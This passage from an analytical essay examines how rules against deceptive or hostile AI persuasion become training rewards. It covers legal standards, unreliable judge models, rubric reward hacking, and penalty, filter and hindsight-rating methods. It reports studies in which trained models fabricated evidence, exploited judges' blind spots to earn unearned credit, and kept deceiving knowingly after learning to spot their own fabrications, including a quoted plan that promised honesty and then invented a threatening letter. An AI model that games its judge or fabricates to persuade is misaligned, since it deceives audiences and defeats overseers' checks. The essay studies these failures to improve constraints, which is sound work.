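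Regulators will normally consider the effect on an average member of the targeted group. That test could have missed the harm that Williams and colleagues' chatbot did to a vulnerable 2% of users. But the guidelines also allow regulators to examine the effect on particular individuals when manipulation is highly personalised.

This makes the rule hard to turn into an instruction about wording. The same sentence might be harmless in a newspaper and illegal in a conversation with someone in a mental health crisis. A developer would have to test how people respond and what happens to them afterwards, which a classifier given only the text cannot do.

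### Deceptive advertisements and deceptive politics

Liability under Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act also depends on the effect on an audience, but the threshold is much lower. Under the Commission's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and matters to the consumer's choice. The Commission does not have to show intent or actual injury. The advertisement that called a watch case silicone would probably break this rule, even if a model invented the detail and the seller never noticed. A half-truth as misleading as "Marsh voted to close a hospital" could also be unlawful in a product advertisement.

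Section 5 applies only to commerce, and the US Constitution makes a similar rule for politics difficult to write. The Supreme Court gives misleading commercial speech no First Amendment protection. But in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), it struck down a law against lying about military medals, declining to treat false statements as unprotected merely because they are false. Federal appeals courts later struck down Minnesota's ban on false campaign statements in 2014 and Ohio's in 2016.

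The difference also has practical reasons. A seller can check what a watch case is made of, but many political claims concern causes or predictions on which experts disagree. The officials who would enforce a ban may belong to one of the competing parties. An accusation of lying can hurt a candidate just before an election, even if a court later rejects it.

EU law makes a similar distinction. Its consumer rules apply even without significant harm, but only to traders. A separate regulation on political advertising requires advertisements to disclose who paid for them and how they were targeted, but not to be true. It allows online targeting only with the recipient's explicit consent to the use of their data, and bans profiling based on sensitive categories of data.

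### How much a law-abiding system could drift

One more email might read, "Marsh voted to close a hospital. Ruritanian newcomers keep arriving, and your family waits longer for a doctor." If each part is true but the waits have grown because doctors are retiring, the email misleads readers about both the hospital and the cause of the delays, and it sets them against the newcomers. Marsh has no libel claim. A German prosecutor would find no clear incitement to hatred, and the harm to any one reader is too small for the AI Act. Consumer law doesn't apply because nothing is for sale.

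A campaign's optimiser could raise the share of such emails from 5% to 60% without breaking any of these rules. The rules apply to particular statements or harmful practices, whereas drift is a change in how often a system produces each kind of content. Misrepresentation in sales pitches is the only kind of drift El and Zou measured that would routinely be unlawful. Populist speeches are legal, and a post that exaggerates a bombing's death toll doesn't libel anyone.

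The EU's Digital Services Act is a partial exception. It requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from their services, including effects on elections and public debate. A rise in hostile posts due to a ranking system could count as such a risk even if every post was lawful. But the duty does not apply to a campaign's own mailing list.

Defenders of free expression argue that much of this gap should remain. *That Violates My Policies* (Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues, 2025) ranks the United States first and the EU second among six jurisdictions for protecting speech in generative AI. It criticises the EU's hate speech rules as broad and its concept of systemic risk as poorly defined. It also finds that AI companies' own rules on hate speech and disinformation are generally vague. Most of the models tested were more willing to write an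 abstract argument on a contentious subject than a social media post for a user to publish. A vague ban on divisiveness could likewise make models less willing to write for a minority party that blames a dominant group for real discrimination.

The argument for narrowing the gap is that automated messaging weakens some of the usual protections against bad speech. Rivals can answer a public speech, but they may never see a private email tailored to one recipient. A newcomer usually can't sue for libel over a general slur on newcomers, because the claimant must be identifiable as an individual. The actual malice rule also depends on there being a publisher who could know that a claim is false, but a campaign can automate its messaging so that nobody knows which claims are false.

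These arguments mostly apply to different kinds of content. The objection to officials judging political truth is strongest for opinions, predictions and disputed claims about causes. It is much weaker for an invented quotation or criminal record, where the facts are easier to establish and the public gains little from the error. A legal ban on divisive but accurate content would be hard to define and, in the United States, almost certainly unconstitutional.

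Campaigns and developers can set stricter limits for themselves, since the First Amendment restrains only the government. They could forbid any factual claim about a person or group that their source material does not support. Enforcing this rule would not require proving intent or harm, and someone with the source material could check compliance. It would stop the claim that Marsh took a bribe, but not the email about the newcomers, unless it also covered what true statements imply. If a few large developers adopted a much broader rule, users might find it harder to express lawful political views.

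## What goes wrong when a ban becomes a training score?

Anyone with the source material can check whether one email makes an unsupported claim, but nobody can read every draft a language model writes during training. To train on a rule, a developer has to turn it into a number. The developer usually writes a guideline, pays people to label example messages under it, and trains or instructs a judge model (a language model that labels whether a message breaks a rule) to apply the same standard. The judge's labels become part of the reward. Errors enter at every step, and the model is trained on a score that contains them.

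### Turning the rule into a question

Some developers skip the labelled examples and write a question for the judge instead. El and Zou based their test for sales pitches on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. They asked GPT-4o whether a pitch recommended, instructed, justified or minimised conduct that would probably count as unfair competition or a deceptive practice. Read literally, the question covers pitches that encourage deception, such as one that advises a shopkeeper to hide defects. A pitch that invents a silicone watch case may well deceive a customer, but it doesn't encourage deception. GPT-4o evidently read the question more loosely, since its verdicts agreed with human labels on 18 of 20 pitches, but a more literal judge could pass nearly every false pitch.

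Wei and colleagues found that a judge model could not reliably identify fabrications when simply asked to look for them. They therefore gave it the numbered evidence and had it sort the prosecutor's statements into uses of real evidence, invented facts, and other claims that went beyond the evidence.

This made the rule easier to apply but narrower. The judge had to ignore conclusions drawn from real evidence, "however unjustified", and its instructions on misrepresentation allowed an accurate quotation followed by an aggressive inference. None of the 11 misaligned strategies covers leaving evidence out. A prosecutor who quoted the incriminating evidence accurately but never mentioned an alibi, or a campaign that told voters only that Ann Marsh had voted to close a hospital, would be marked as using none of them.

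### People who label the same message differently

Hate speech is harder to define this precisely. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), which studies hate speech on TikTok, notes that labelling becomes harder when bias is implied, or when labellers must distinguish hostility toward a group from criticism of a policy. Messages about immigration often raise both problems. "Ruritanian newcomers are the reason you can't see a doctor" could be a complaint about health planning or an attack on Ruritanians. More detailed guidelines may not solve this. The paper cites German research in which labellers' agreement was low even with detailed guidelines.

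*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) measured disagreement about posts on US elections. On average, two people gave the same answer to whether a post was hate speech 91% of the time. That sounds high, but people who rarely use a label will mostly agree by chance. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For hate speech, the average was 0.32. Working backwards from these averages, chance agreement was about 87%, as we would expect if each person labelled about 7% of posts as hate speech. Two people would then both apply the label to the same post only about 2.5% of the time. So when one person called a post hate speech, another agreed little more than a third of the time. This is a rough reconstruction, but it shows that agreement was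 weak on the posts a ban is meant to catch.

The disagreement also depends on who does the labelling. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap and colleagues found that conservative labellers, and those who scored highly on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. In the newer election study, people further to the right were more likely to call a post hate speech. The two results are compatible because the studies used different material and people may notice hostility more readily when it targets their own side. A developer therefore can't correct for labellers' politics by making every conservative's labels slightly stricter. The correlation with ideology in the election study was only about 0.14, so most of the disagreement had other causes.

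*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a paper on slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed, cites evidence that amateurs label more text as hate speech than experts do, even when both have had training. It also cites a study in which models trained on the same texts performed differently depending on the labellers' first language, age and education.

Developers commonly label messages by majority vote, which discards disagreement among the raters. A message that three out of five raters call hateful gets the same label as one that all five call hateful. The label also depends on whom the developer hired, so two companies could adopt the same written ban and train their models to respect different limits.

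### Where judge models make mistakes

Language models agree least with human labellers on messages that the labellers themselves disagree about. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found that this disagreement was the best predictor of whether a model agreed with a labeller, and that the labellers' sex, race and education mattered far less. Part of this is unavoidable, since no answer can match more than half of an evenly divided group. But a model used as a judge may have good average accuracy mainly because of easy cases, and will probably be less reliable on implied hostility and coded terms.

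*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable judges, reports that 18 judges scored between 56% and 85% on the harder half of a set of disputed criteria. The scores are for balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's success rate on criteria that a response met and on those it didn't, so guessing would score 50%. These were not tests of hate speech, but they suggest that the choice of judge matters a great deal in disputed cases, and that even the best judge makes many mistakes.

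Context can also mislead a judge. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* cites evidence that party cues affect how language models label political text, and adds that the way researchers assemble examples can bias a classifier toward words about identity. Such a classifier might flag a sympathetic message because it mentions Ruritanians and pass a hostile one that only hints at them. Reclaimed slurs look hateful when the speaker may not be. *IYKYK* concludes that automated moderation does not capture communities' varied attitudes toward these words, so a strict ban could silence some of the people it was meant to protect.

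### Ten thousand messages

Suppose a developer has a much better judge than these, one that catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags only 1% of acceptable messages. Suppose also that 100 of 10,000 messages break the rule.

| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rule (100 messages) | 95 | 5 |
| Respects the rule (9,900 messages) | 99 | 9,801 |

More than half of the 194 flags are wrong. Acceptable messages far outnumber violations, so even a 1% error rate on them produces 99 false flags. If training penalises every flagged message, it will discourage legitimate criticism that resembles a violation as well as actual violations.

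The judge classifies 98.96% of the messages correctly. A judge that never flagged anything would get 99% right, so a developer can learn almost nothing from overall accuracy when violations are rare.

El and Zou's check of their judge has a related weakness. For each of their five tests, they compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human labels on ten positive and ten negative examples. Their F1 scores combine the share of flags that are correct with the share of violations caught. The score was about 0.9 for four tests and 0.75 for encouragement of unsafe behaviour, where GPT-4o caught only six of the ten cases. El and Zou attribute the misses to language that sounds supportive but indirectly encourages risk.

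Half of these examples were violations, but GPT-4o flagged only about 1% to 3% of the sales pitches in the experiments. The imaginary judge in the table would have an F1 score of 0.97 on an evenly balanced sample but only 0.65 on the 10,000 messages. GPT-4o flagged 0.91% of untrained Qwen's sales pitches. If it wrongly flagged one acceptable pitch in 200, more than half of those flags would be mistakes. Ten acceptable examples are far too few to rule out that error rate.

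It is also unclear how El and Zou found the positive examples. They describe selecting ten positive and ten negative cases and then labelling them by hand. If GPT-4o's own verdicts decided which cases were positive, the four disagreements about unsafe encouragement would be false positives instead of misses.

Rare categories also inflate the agreement rate for the judge that Wei and colleagues used. Reviewers agreed with 95% of its verdicts across all 11 misaligned strategies, but with 91% for the six most common ones. The corresponding kappas were 0.81 and 0.78. This is still far better than the agreement on hate speech, probably because the reviewers had a fixed list of evidence and could see the judge's answers.

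### Selecting the violations that the judge misses

In the example above, only five of the 9,806 passing messages break the rule, or about 0.05%. This would be excellent protection if a campaign sent passing messages at random, but an optimiser picks the most persuasive ones.

Suppose, as in the earlier calculation with fundraising emails, that drafts that break the rule score one standard deviation higher on average and that the campaign sends the highest-scoring of twelve passing drafts. Then 0.19% of sent messages break the rule, nearly four times the share among passing drafts. The judge is still very useful at this stage, since without it about 3.6% of sent messages would break the rule.

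If the campaign retrains its model on the winners, the result depends on why the judge missed those violations. The misses may be random, in which case the judge has a 95% chance of catching any violation, even a close copy of one it missed before. Or the judge may have a blind spot, in which case it always catches 95% of the kinds of violation in the first batch and never catches the rest. The table assumes that the retrained model reproduces the winners' mix of messages.

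| Share of sent messages that break the rule | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses are random | 0.19% | 0.04% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Judge has a blind spot | 0.19% | 0.7% | 2.6% | 9% | 29% |

Both judges catch 95% of violations in the original test. The judge that misses violations at random removes them faster than selection can multiply them. When the judge has a blind spot, the kind of violation it can't detect spreads, while the kinds it can detect disappear from the model's drafts. By the fifth round, all of this judge's flags are false positives, and the developer might conclude that the ban has worked.

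A test on ordinary messages can't distinguish these two cases. The developer would have to retest the judge on messages from the optimised model, with people or a different judge looking for what the first judge missed.

The calculation also depends on violations being more persuasive than other messages. In the experiments with people, false claims seemed to persuade about as well as true ones. If violations have no persuasive advantage, even those in a blind spot would stay at about 0.05% of messages.

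### Models that learn the rubric

Real judges seem to have blind spots. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and the reward depended on which criteria a judge decided the answer met. A panel of three stronger models graded the same answers but did not influence the training.

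GPT-4o-mini was the weaker of the two judges. Before training, it wrongly gave credit on 10.3% of the medical criteria and wrongly refused it on 6.8%. As training went on, Mahmoud and colleagues checked the criteria on which the model had just begun to earn credit. They counted a credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it.

| Judge used in training | Subject | Share of new credits that were wrong |
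|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, a growing share of what the model learned was how to get credit it had not earned. This did not show in the reward, which was still at or near its highest at the end of training. By then, however, the model had lost a quarter of its improvement on a separate medical benchmark.

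GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but both models made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions. A common error was giving full credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion. The mix barely changed during training. The errors look more systematic than random, which suggests that a second judge may miss many of the same things as the first.

A better judge also can't enforce a criterion that is missing from the rubric. On the medical questions, the model trained with the stronger judge beat the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts when the panel used the rubric. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

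Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics caused this by mostly rewarding answers for what they included. About 90% of the weight went to criteria for including content, and the share of these that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. Only 8.6% of the weight went to criteria for being correct or leaving out unwanted content, and the share of these that answers met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways in which it might mislead. The longer answers also contained more incorrect claims, as did the information-heavy conversations in the *Levers* study.

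A ban is the neglected kind of criterion, since it tells a model what to leave out. But Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test a rubric made up mainly of prohibitions, and their models were answering questions, not persuading anyone. They also ran each training configuration only once, and their evidence on what caused the decline in quality is correlational.

Other research suggests that models exploit many, but not all, of a judge's weaknesses. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a way to study this by building known biases into a judge. According to *Checking the Checkers*, models in an experiment of this kind learned to exploit six of eight biases after between 68 and 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two. An AI auditor without access to the judge flagged all six affected runs. The same review describes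 a checklist judge that was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard test but produced better models when used for training. A developer who picks a judge by its test accuracy may therefore end up with a worse model.

### Claims that nobody can check yet

The messages discussed so far had correct labels, even if people or models failed to find them. Other claims can't be checked when they are made. "Marsh's budget will double waiting times" may take two years to prove right or wrong, but training requires a label within seconds. If the developer counts unverifiable claims as violations, the model can't make ordinary political predictions. If the developer allows them, training can reward the model for making claims that nobody can refute yet.

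Checking messages against a source avoids the delay, but it measures whether a message matches the source rather than whether it is true. In El and Zou's example of the Quetta bombing, the post gave a higher death toll than the article. Death tolls often rise after the first reports, so the post's figure could have proved more accurate, although the model had no basis for it. Conversely, a post that repeats a mistake in the article will pass the check.

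### Harm that no single message contains

Suppose newcomers committed 10 of a county's 200 burglaries last year. A campaign sends 200,000 emails, each accurately describing one of those ten. Every email passes a fact-check, but together they give the impression that newcomers commit the county's burglaries, when other people committed 95% of them.

Messages to different groups can also contradict one another. A candidate might promise homeowners that no new housing will be built nearby and promise tenants thousands of new homes. Either promise is ordinary by itself, but the candidate can't keep both. A judge that reads one message at a time can't find either problem. It would need to see all the messages, who received them and, for the burglaries, the county's crime figures.

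Even then, the verdict is hard to turn into a training signal. If a batch of emails blames newcomers too often, the developer could penalise all of them, including the harmless ones, or pick some to penalise even though no single email broke a rule. Averages over the batch can also hide harm to a small group, such as the vulnerable users in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

### Content just inside the limit

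Many rules concern matters of degree, such as how hostile a message may be. Suppose a judge rates the hostility of a campaign's emails from 0 to 10, and the developer bans anything above 6. The emails averaged 3 before optimisation, but angrier ones raise more money. Selecting for donations will push them toward 6, where they earn the most without a penalty, and average hostility could nearly double with no recorded violation.

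Errors in the ratings make this worse. A careful reader would give a 7 to some emails that the judge rates 5.9, and if hostility brings in money, those emails are likely to be among the best performers. The developer could lower the limit to 4, but many emails would then score just below 4, and the judge would block more legitimate criticism.

A yes-or-no label creates a different problem because it adds no penalty for violations after the first. Wei and colleagues counted every invented claim for their analysis, but the label they used for penalties in training recorded only whether a trial contained any. A prosecutor who had already invented a witness would therefore receive no extra penalty for inventing a confession as well.

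## Which ways of building in a constraint work, and what do they cost?

A developer can put a rule into the prompt, the training examples, a filter on finished messages or the reward itself. Wei and colleagues used their Old Bailey prosecutor to test all of these except the filter. Instructions and clean examples helped at first, but the benefit faded once training rewarded belief change. A penalty in the reward had a lasting effect, but it also prevented most of the gain in persuasiveness that training would otherwise have produced. It was better at removing coercion than distortion.

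### Instructions and clean examples

An instruction in the prompt is the easiest constraint to add. El-Sayed and colleagues suggest asking a model for an academic style, giving it the role of a neutral reporter or listing the manipulative tactics it must avoid. They warn that the results are unpredictable and that it is often unclear why a prompt has failed. Still, an instruction can achieve a lot without retraining. Telling GPT-4o to argue accurately made it more than 60% less effective at promoting conspiracy theories and hardly affected how well it debunked them.

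Training for approval or persuasion is a harder test of written instructions. El and Zou told their models to stay faithful to their sources, but improper content mostly increased anyway. Wei and colleagues' basic prompt also asked for honesty, so they tried a much fuller prompt that defined all 42 persuasion strategies, allowed 31 and forbade the 11 misaligned ones.

They also trained the prosecutor model to imitate clean examples. To get these, they set aside 200 of the 1,121 training cases, had a model argue them, and kept only the 614 trials in which the judge model found no misaligned strategy. In one version the prosecutor model produced its own examples, and in another GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model, produced them. The table shows how much each method reduced the number of different misaligned strategies per trial before any reinforcement learning (RL).

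| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Full guidance in the prompt | −6.2% | −13.8% |
| Guidance and the model's own clean examples | −19.2% | −27.2% |
| Guidance and GPT-5.4-mini's clean examples | −45.1% | −16.4% |

When RL then rewarded only belief change, the models quickly returned to misaligned strategies. Those that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat better than the ordinary models at the same stage of training. We would expect the good habits to fade, because the reward did nothing to maintain them.

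One trial shows that an instruction doesn't guarantee compliance, even when the model restates it correctly. Samuel Harvey, a horse-dealer, was accused of assaulting an attorney on 3 November 1849. Qwen3-4B had the full guidance and wrote "No false claims or misrepresentation" in its plan for the third speech. In the same plan, it introduced a threatening letter that appears nowhere in the evidence. In the speech, it dated the letter to 1 November, described that as a week before the assault, and quoted a threat made against Harvey rather than by him.

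Another way to preserve good behaviour is to penalise any departure from the original model, as the β term did in Meta's training of AdLlama. Wei and colleagues' training included a small penalty of this kind, which didn't prevent the drift, though a larger one might. El and Zou cite research in which such penalties reduced misalignment but also made the models perform worse. This loss of performance is hard to avoid because the penalty applies to any change in what the model writes, whether that is a better honest argument or an invented witness.

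### Filtering finished messages

A filter blocks messages that a classifier flags, without changing the model that writes them. El-Sayed and colleagues note that Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds tools for moderating online comments, has trained classifiers to recognise fearmongering, scapegoating and alienation. A scapegoating classifier might catch an email that blames newcomers for long waits at the doctor, which a fact-checker could pass and the law mostly permits. El-Sayed and colleagues also cite a study that got excellent results from a safety classifier with as few as 80 labelled examples. But they do not test any of these tools on optimised messages, and they warn that classifiers built from a prompt and a handful of examples are easy to exploit.

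How much a filter lowers the score of the best available draft depends on which drafts it removes. Suppose a campaign writes twelve drafts whose scores are normally distributed. On average, the best one scores 1.63 standard deviations above a typical draft. If the filter removes two drafts at random, the best of the remaining ten scores 1.54, and the campaign can make up the loss by writing two more. If the filter always removes the top draft, the campaign has to send the runner-up, which scores only 1.12 on average.

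False claims seemed to persuade people about as well as true ones in the experiments described earlier, so a filter that removes false claims should usually reduce persuasiveness only slightly. A filter that removes hostile messages may reduce performance more if the campaign is optimising for shares or likes.

However, rejecting every message that contains an error disproportionately removes messages with many claims, which were the most persuasive in those experiments. If each claim has a 90% chance of being accurate and errors are independent, a message with five claims has a 59% chance of being error-free, but one with 25 claims has only a 7% chance. Deleting only the false claims would reduce persuasiveness much less than rejecting the whole message.

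### Subtracting a penalty from the reward

Wei and colleagues next changed the reward itself:

r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 × r_f − λ × (number of different misaligned strategies detected)

Only the last term is new. The researchers set the penalty weight λ to 0.3 and trained for 200 steps, twice as long as the runs without a penalty. All the models had the full guidance in their prompt and argued before the stubborn juror.

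| Clean examples used before RL | Misaligned strategies, Qwen3-4B | Misaligned strategies, Qwen3-8B | Belief shift, Qwen3-4B | Belief shift, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −56.7% | −55.3% | +27.3% | +26.0% |
| From GPT-5.4-mini | −72.1% | −60.5% | +31.0% | +48.5% |

Models that had learned from their own clean examples ended up about where the models with no examples did.

The paper doesn't say what these percentages are measured against. The belief shifts only make sense as improvements on the models before RL, because training without a penalty had already produced an average shift of 0.86 out of a possible 0.9, and no model could have improved on that by 26%. The reductions in misaligned strategies could be relative to the models either before RL or after training without a penalty. Either way, a 55% cut would leave the models using fewer misaligned strategies than they did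 before RL, because training without a penalty raised the number by only a little over 25%.

We can roughly estimate the loss in persuasion by applying the percentages to the shifts the models achieved with the ordinary prompt before RL, which were 0.49 for Qwen3-4B and 0.37 for Qwen3-8B. The models with the guidance may have started from slightly different levels.

| | Before RL | RL with no penalty | RL with penalty | GPT-5.4-mini's examples, then RL with penalty |
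|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.49 | 0.86 | about 0.62 | about 0.64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.37 | 0.86 | about 0.47 | about 0.55 |

On these figures, the models trained with a penalty kept only about a fifth to two-fifths of the persuasiveness that unrestricted training added. That is a large loss for a company selling persuasion, but it is less clear that the audience lost anything. The unrestricted prosecutors brought the juror to near certainty in almost every case, largely with invented evidence, and any effective constraint would remove the persuasiveness gained that way. Wei and colleagues judge that the best compromise combines guidance, GPT-5.4-mini's examples and the penalty, and report that this combination made the two small models comparable to GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

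Most of the reduction was in coercive strategies, such as telling the juror what to believe, rather than distortive ones, such as inventing or misrepresenting evidence. The same pattern appeared when the prosecutor models sold houses or gave nutrition advice. The overall trade-off was similar with a different juror model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and with a larger prosecutor, Qwen3-14B.

The judge model both supplied the labels for the penalty and measured the results, so if the prosecutor learned to distort evidence in ways the judge doesn't notice, this would appear in the figures as progress. The check by doctoral students gives some reassurance because it included trials from penalised prosecutors halfway through training.

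The Ackerman and Gutteridge case, about the sailor's stolen clothes, shows both the improvement and its limits. The prosecutor trained without a penalty invented a written confession and a surveillance video. The penalised prosecutor relied on the clothes under the bed, the locked room and the defendants' denials, and its second speech still brought the juror to 0.82. But neither of the two speeches Wei and colleagues reproduce mentions Mrs Ackerman's testimony that she carried the bag into the front room herself. That testimony might have helped the defence, but the penalty does not cover omitted evidence.

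### What a penalty of 0.3 can deter

Under a fixed penalty, a fabrication still increases the reward if it raises the juror's final belief by more than the expected penalty, so training will reinforce it.

The juror's belief starts at 0.1, so a prosecutor can gain at most 0.9 from changing it. The penalty is 0.3 for one detected strategy and 0.9 for three different ones, which cancels even a perfect result. Suppose that fabricating evidence would bring the juror to 0.96, the average for prosecutors trained without a penalty. If this were detected as a single strategy, the prosecutor would still score higher by fabricating whenever honest argument alone would have left the juror below 0.66.

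| Juror's belief after honest argument | Extra belief from fabricating | Detection rate needed to make fabrication unprofitable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.66 | no rate is high enough |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | no rate is high enough |
| 0.7 | 0.26 | 87% |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 53% |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 20% |

The last column follows from the expected penalty, which is λ multiplied by the chance of detection. If the judge detects fabrication in half of the trials that contain it, the expected penalty is 0.15 instead of 0.3. False alarms weaken the deterrent further because honest speeches are then penalised too. If the judge flags a share q of dishonest trials and a share f of honest ones, dishonesty raises the expected penalty by λ × (q − f). With q at 80% and f at 10%, the increase is 0.21.

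On this reasoning, the penalty deters fabrication best when the honest case is already strong and fails when it is weak, which is when the defendant is most likely to be innocent. This is an inference from the formula, because Wei and colleagues do not report results by the strength of the evidence.

The judge gives a single yes-or-no label for the whole trial, so if detection is perfect, the penalty is 0.3 whether there is one fabrication or six. If the judge has an independent 50% chance of detecting each fabrication, extra ones add only a little risk of a penalty.

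| Fabrications in the trial | Expected penalty, charged once per trial | Expected penalty, charged for each detected claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.295 | 0.90 |

Under the once-per-trial rule, going from five fabrications to six adds less than 0.005 to the penalty. Penalising each fabricated claim separately would remove this leniency. The judge already listed the fabricated claims individually, so this was possible, but Wei and colleagues don't report trying it. The change would also increase the penalty from false alarms, particularly for an honest speech that contains many facts.

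This arithmetic may help explain why distortion was harder to remove than coercion. The taxonomy has seven coercive strategies and four distortive ones, so one overbearing passage might be penalised several times, while any number of invented facts is penalised only once. Coercion may also have been easier to remove because a prosecutor can drop a phrase such as "I urge you to update your belief" and keep the argument around it, but has nothing honest to put in place of an invented confession. Both explanations are inferences that Wei and colleagues did not test.

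The arithmetic may also explain why examples from a stronger model helped. Better honest arguments move a case down the first table, from the rows where fabrication is worthwhile to those where the penalty can deter it. The results for Qwen3-8B fit this explanation. Before RL, its own clean examples reduced misaligned strategies more than GPT-5.4-mini's did, but they helped little once training began. Learning to argue well seems to have mattered more than starting with fewer violations.

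### Adjusting the penalty until the limit holds

A developer who wants a real limit can treat λ as something to adjust. The aim is then to maximise the average belief shift, μ_T − μ_0, on the condition that the alignment score L stays at or above a chosen level L₀. In practice, the developer might set a maximum violation rate v₀, measure the actual rate v after each round of training, and update the penalty weight:

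new λ = old λ + η × (v − v₀)

where η controls the size of each adjustment, and λ never falls below zero. Suppose the limit is 5% of messages and η is 0.5. If the judge finds violations in 45% of messages, λ rises from 0.3 to 0.5. If it finds them in 25% of the next batch, λ rises to 0.6. Once the rate reaches 5%, λ stops changing, and if the rate falls lower, λ eases off. The developer doesn't have to guess the right price in advance, and the penalty grows if the model finds a more profitable way to break the rule.

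Wei and colleagues define aligned persuasion in this constrained form but train with λ fixed at 0.3, so their results can't show whether a rising penalty would have removed the remaining distortion or how much further it would have reduced persuasiveness.

Adjusting λ doesn't correct for an unreliable judge, because the limit applies only to the violations the judge detects. If it detects half of them and raises no false alarms, a detected rate of 5% means a true rate of 10%. The problem is worse for any kind of violation the judge never detects, because raising λ doesn't increase the expected penalty for it.

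False alarms cause the opposite problem. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 1% of acceptable messages and the developer sets a limit of 0.5%. Even a perfectly honest model would exceed it, so λ would keep rising until the model avoided legitimate messages that the judge tends to flag. The limit should therefore be no lower than the judge's false-alarm rate.

A limit of 5% across all users would also allow a chatbot to harm all of the vulnerable 2% in Williams and colleagues' experiment. The developer would need a separate limit for that group, and would have to know who belongs to it.

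### Recognising a fabrication is not the same as avoiding it

Training had made the prosecutor models worse at recognising their own fabrications. To restore that ability, Wei and colleagues added a second training objective that rewarded the model for correctly labelling claims as true or false mid-trial.

The fabricated claims averaged fewer than ten words and the real evidence more than 32, so a model could have passed this test by learning to call short claims false. To prevent this, the researchers added real items with one detail changed, which were false but long, and paraphrases of real items, which were true but differently worded. There were 481 training examples of each of the four kinds.

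The models became almost perfect at identifying fabrications but still used about as many misaligned strategies per trial as models trained on belief change alone. Training with the penalty reduced misaligned strategies but did not significantly improve detection.

This result is evidence against the idea that drift comes mainly from ignorance. The second objective rewarded the model for answering correctly when asked, but the main reward still favoured successful fabrication in a speech. If the models kept fabricating as often as before, more of those fabrications would count as knowing deception, because the models could now recognise them. A developer could use the improved detector to filter speeches or assign penalties, but Wei and colleagues tested detection only as one of the prosecutor's own skills.

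### Collecting ratings after people learn the facts

All the methods so far keep the audience's immediate response as the main reward and try to limit the side effects. A developer can instead base the reward on something else, such as people's ratings of how manipulative a message is. But El-Sayed and colleagues point out that raters may not notice manipulation, or may even like it when it takes the form of flattery.

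*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) changes when the rating takes place. A customer who rates a shopping chatbot at the end of a conversation has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot's claims shape that prediction. The paper's method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, simulates the purchase and its outcome before asking for the rating. The simulation can leave out what the chatbot said, so exaggerating does not influence the outcome. According to the paper's theory, this advantage remains even if the simulation is somewhat inaccurate.

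In the main experiment, a chatbot could see the features and prices of three products. The simulated customer could not see the features and saw the prices only in some versions. The customer's true benefit was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacked the feature they needed. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Someone who paid $1,000 when the cheapest suitable product cost $800 would have a benefit of 0.8.

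Suppose a customer wants an 8K television and none of the three on offer is 8K. If the chatbot falsely says that one is, the customer may leave happy with a purchase worth −1. If it tells the truth, the customer buys nothing and scores 0. The lie may get a higher rating than the truth immediately, but it should get a lower one after delivery. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two televisions were 8K, while the one trained on later ratings said that none of the three was.

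Training Llama-2-7B on immediate ratings steadily raised customers' average satisfaction but lowered their average true benefit until it was negative, so the average customer would have done better to buy nothing. Training it on hindsight ratings raised both, and the average benefit ended up positive. The contrast was similar when Llama-3-8B recommended restaurants and courses.

The chatbots trained on later ratings also did better on general tests of truthfulness, even though they had trained only on shopping. Those trained on immediate ratings did worse than before. Unlike the penalty on the prosecutor, this method didn't force a choice between honesty and satisfaction, because it rewarded chatbots for how satisfied customers were once they knew the facts. A seller would still lose the sales that depended on false claims.

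Most of this evidence comes from simulations that used Llama-3.1-70B to generate the customers' behaviour and outcomes. Liang and colleagues also report that their method improved real benefit and satisfaction in an online study with people. A company could apply the same idea without simulation by scoring an advertisement only after the return period ends.

The method suits political messages less well. A television either has 8K resolution or doesn't, but the effects of a budget may take years to appear, and people will disagree about what caused them. A simulation that showed voters how a policy would turn out would build its designer's political assumptions into the reward. Hindsight also wouldn't necessarily discourage hostility, because a supporter who enjoyed an email blaming newcomers may never learn anything that makes them regret it.

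### Ranking for approval across groups

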